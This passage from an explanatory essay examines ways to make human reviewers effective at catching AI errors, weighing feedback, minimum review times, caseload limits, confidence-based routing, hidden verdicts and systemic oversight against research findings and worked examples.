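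Feedback on its own may achieve little. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Giving feedback also takes extra work because somebody has to establish the right answer, which is sometimes impossible. If feedback arrives while reviewers can still change their decisions, they can submit a guess and then correct it.

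### Minimum times and caseload limits

A minimum time per case is easy to enforce and would prevent decisions made in 1.2 seconds. But in earlier research that Becker and colleagues describe, making people wait before they answered did not stop them from missing rare targets. Showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not help either.

A minimum review time mainly slows down easy cases. German radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on mammograms that an AI had tagged as normal, so a 30-second minimum would nearly double their time on them, with no clear benefit. Reviewers can also do something else, such as answer email, until the time is up. The time stamps that Laux and Ruschemeier propose as evidence of inattention would then look normal and be much less useful.

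A caseload limit lets reviewers spend more time on hard cases without making them spend longer on easy ones. In the effort model, it makes checking less burdensome, and the experiments with time limits also give some reason to expect it to help.

However, those experiments limited time per case or for the whole task and did not test a lower caseload. Reviewers used to a fast pace may also keep working quickly, as Swaroop and colleagues' participants did after the timers disappeared. Halving each person's caseload means hiring about twice as many reviewers. An employer could evade a caseload limit by bundling several decisions into one "case", and reviewers who can go home once they finish would still have a reason to rush.

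### Fewer cases, or evidence without a verdict

Employers can also send people only the cases where the AI is unsure. This reduces the workload and makes errors more common among the cases people see. Suppose an AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and half of these errors are in the 500 cases where it is least confident. One in five of those 500 cases then contains an error, and reviewers who catch 70% of these errors prevent 70 mistakes. If they reviewed all 10,000 cases and caught 30% of the errors, they would prevent 60 mistakes with 20 times as many checks.

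In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment, letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest was more accurate than using the AI alone. But no person checks the confident cases, so the AI's errors there go uncaught, and in the example there are 100 of them. The law can also rule out this arrangement, as the EU's directive on platform work does by requiring a human being to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, however confident the software is.

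An employer who wants to save money can game this arrangement by letting the AI decide cases alone at lower levels of confidence. Having reviewers also check a random sample of those cases would show how many errors this causes.

In the fact-checking experiment, showing reviewers evidence without the AI's verdict helped beginners, but the benefit disappeared as they gained practice. Reviewers also take longer this way than when they see a verdict. A reviewer in a hurry could paste the evidence into another chatbot and copy its verdict, which would defeat the purpose of hiding the first one.

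### Reviewers who cannot judge the output

All of these measures depend on reviewers being able to recognise an error if they look for it. If they have no chance of catching one, no reward can make checking worthwhile. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had almost no chance of catching errors in GPT-4's answers about law and medicine.

Gaube and colleagues point out that relying on AI can make this worse, because people who stop doing the work themselves lose the expertise they need to oversee it. They call for long-term investment in training, which would take some of reviewers' time away from their cases. They also warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations. A large penalty for missed errors would add to that risk if reviewers could not realistically find them.

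People can also oversee an AI system by reviewing many cases together. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts, and systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Someone who can't tell whether a particular answer is right may still be able to see that the system's performance is getting worse.

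Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a hiring system invites three out of ten women and four out of ten men to an interview. Each decision might look reasonable, but women's invitation rate is only 75% of men's, below the provider's 80% minimum. With so few applicants, inviting one more woman would close the gap, so an overseer would need many more cases to establish that the system treats women worse.

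The reply is convincing when an organisation can eventually learn whether the AI was right. A hospital can compare the scans that an AI cleared with the cancers doctors diagnosed later, even if its radiologists could not have seen the tumours at the time. A court can't check its decisions this way for defendants it kept in jail. If neither the reviewer nor any later record can reveal an error, better pay and more time will not make the reviewer an effective safeguard, and the employer needs a different reviewer or a narrower use for the AI.
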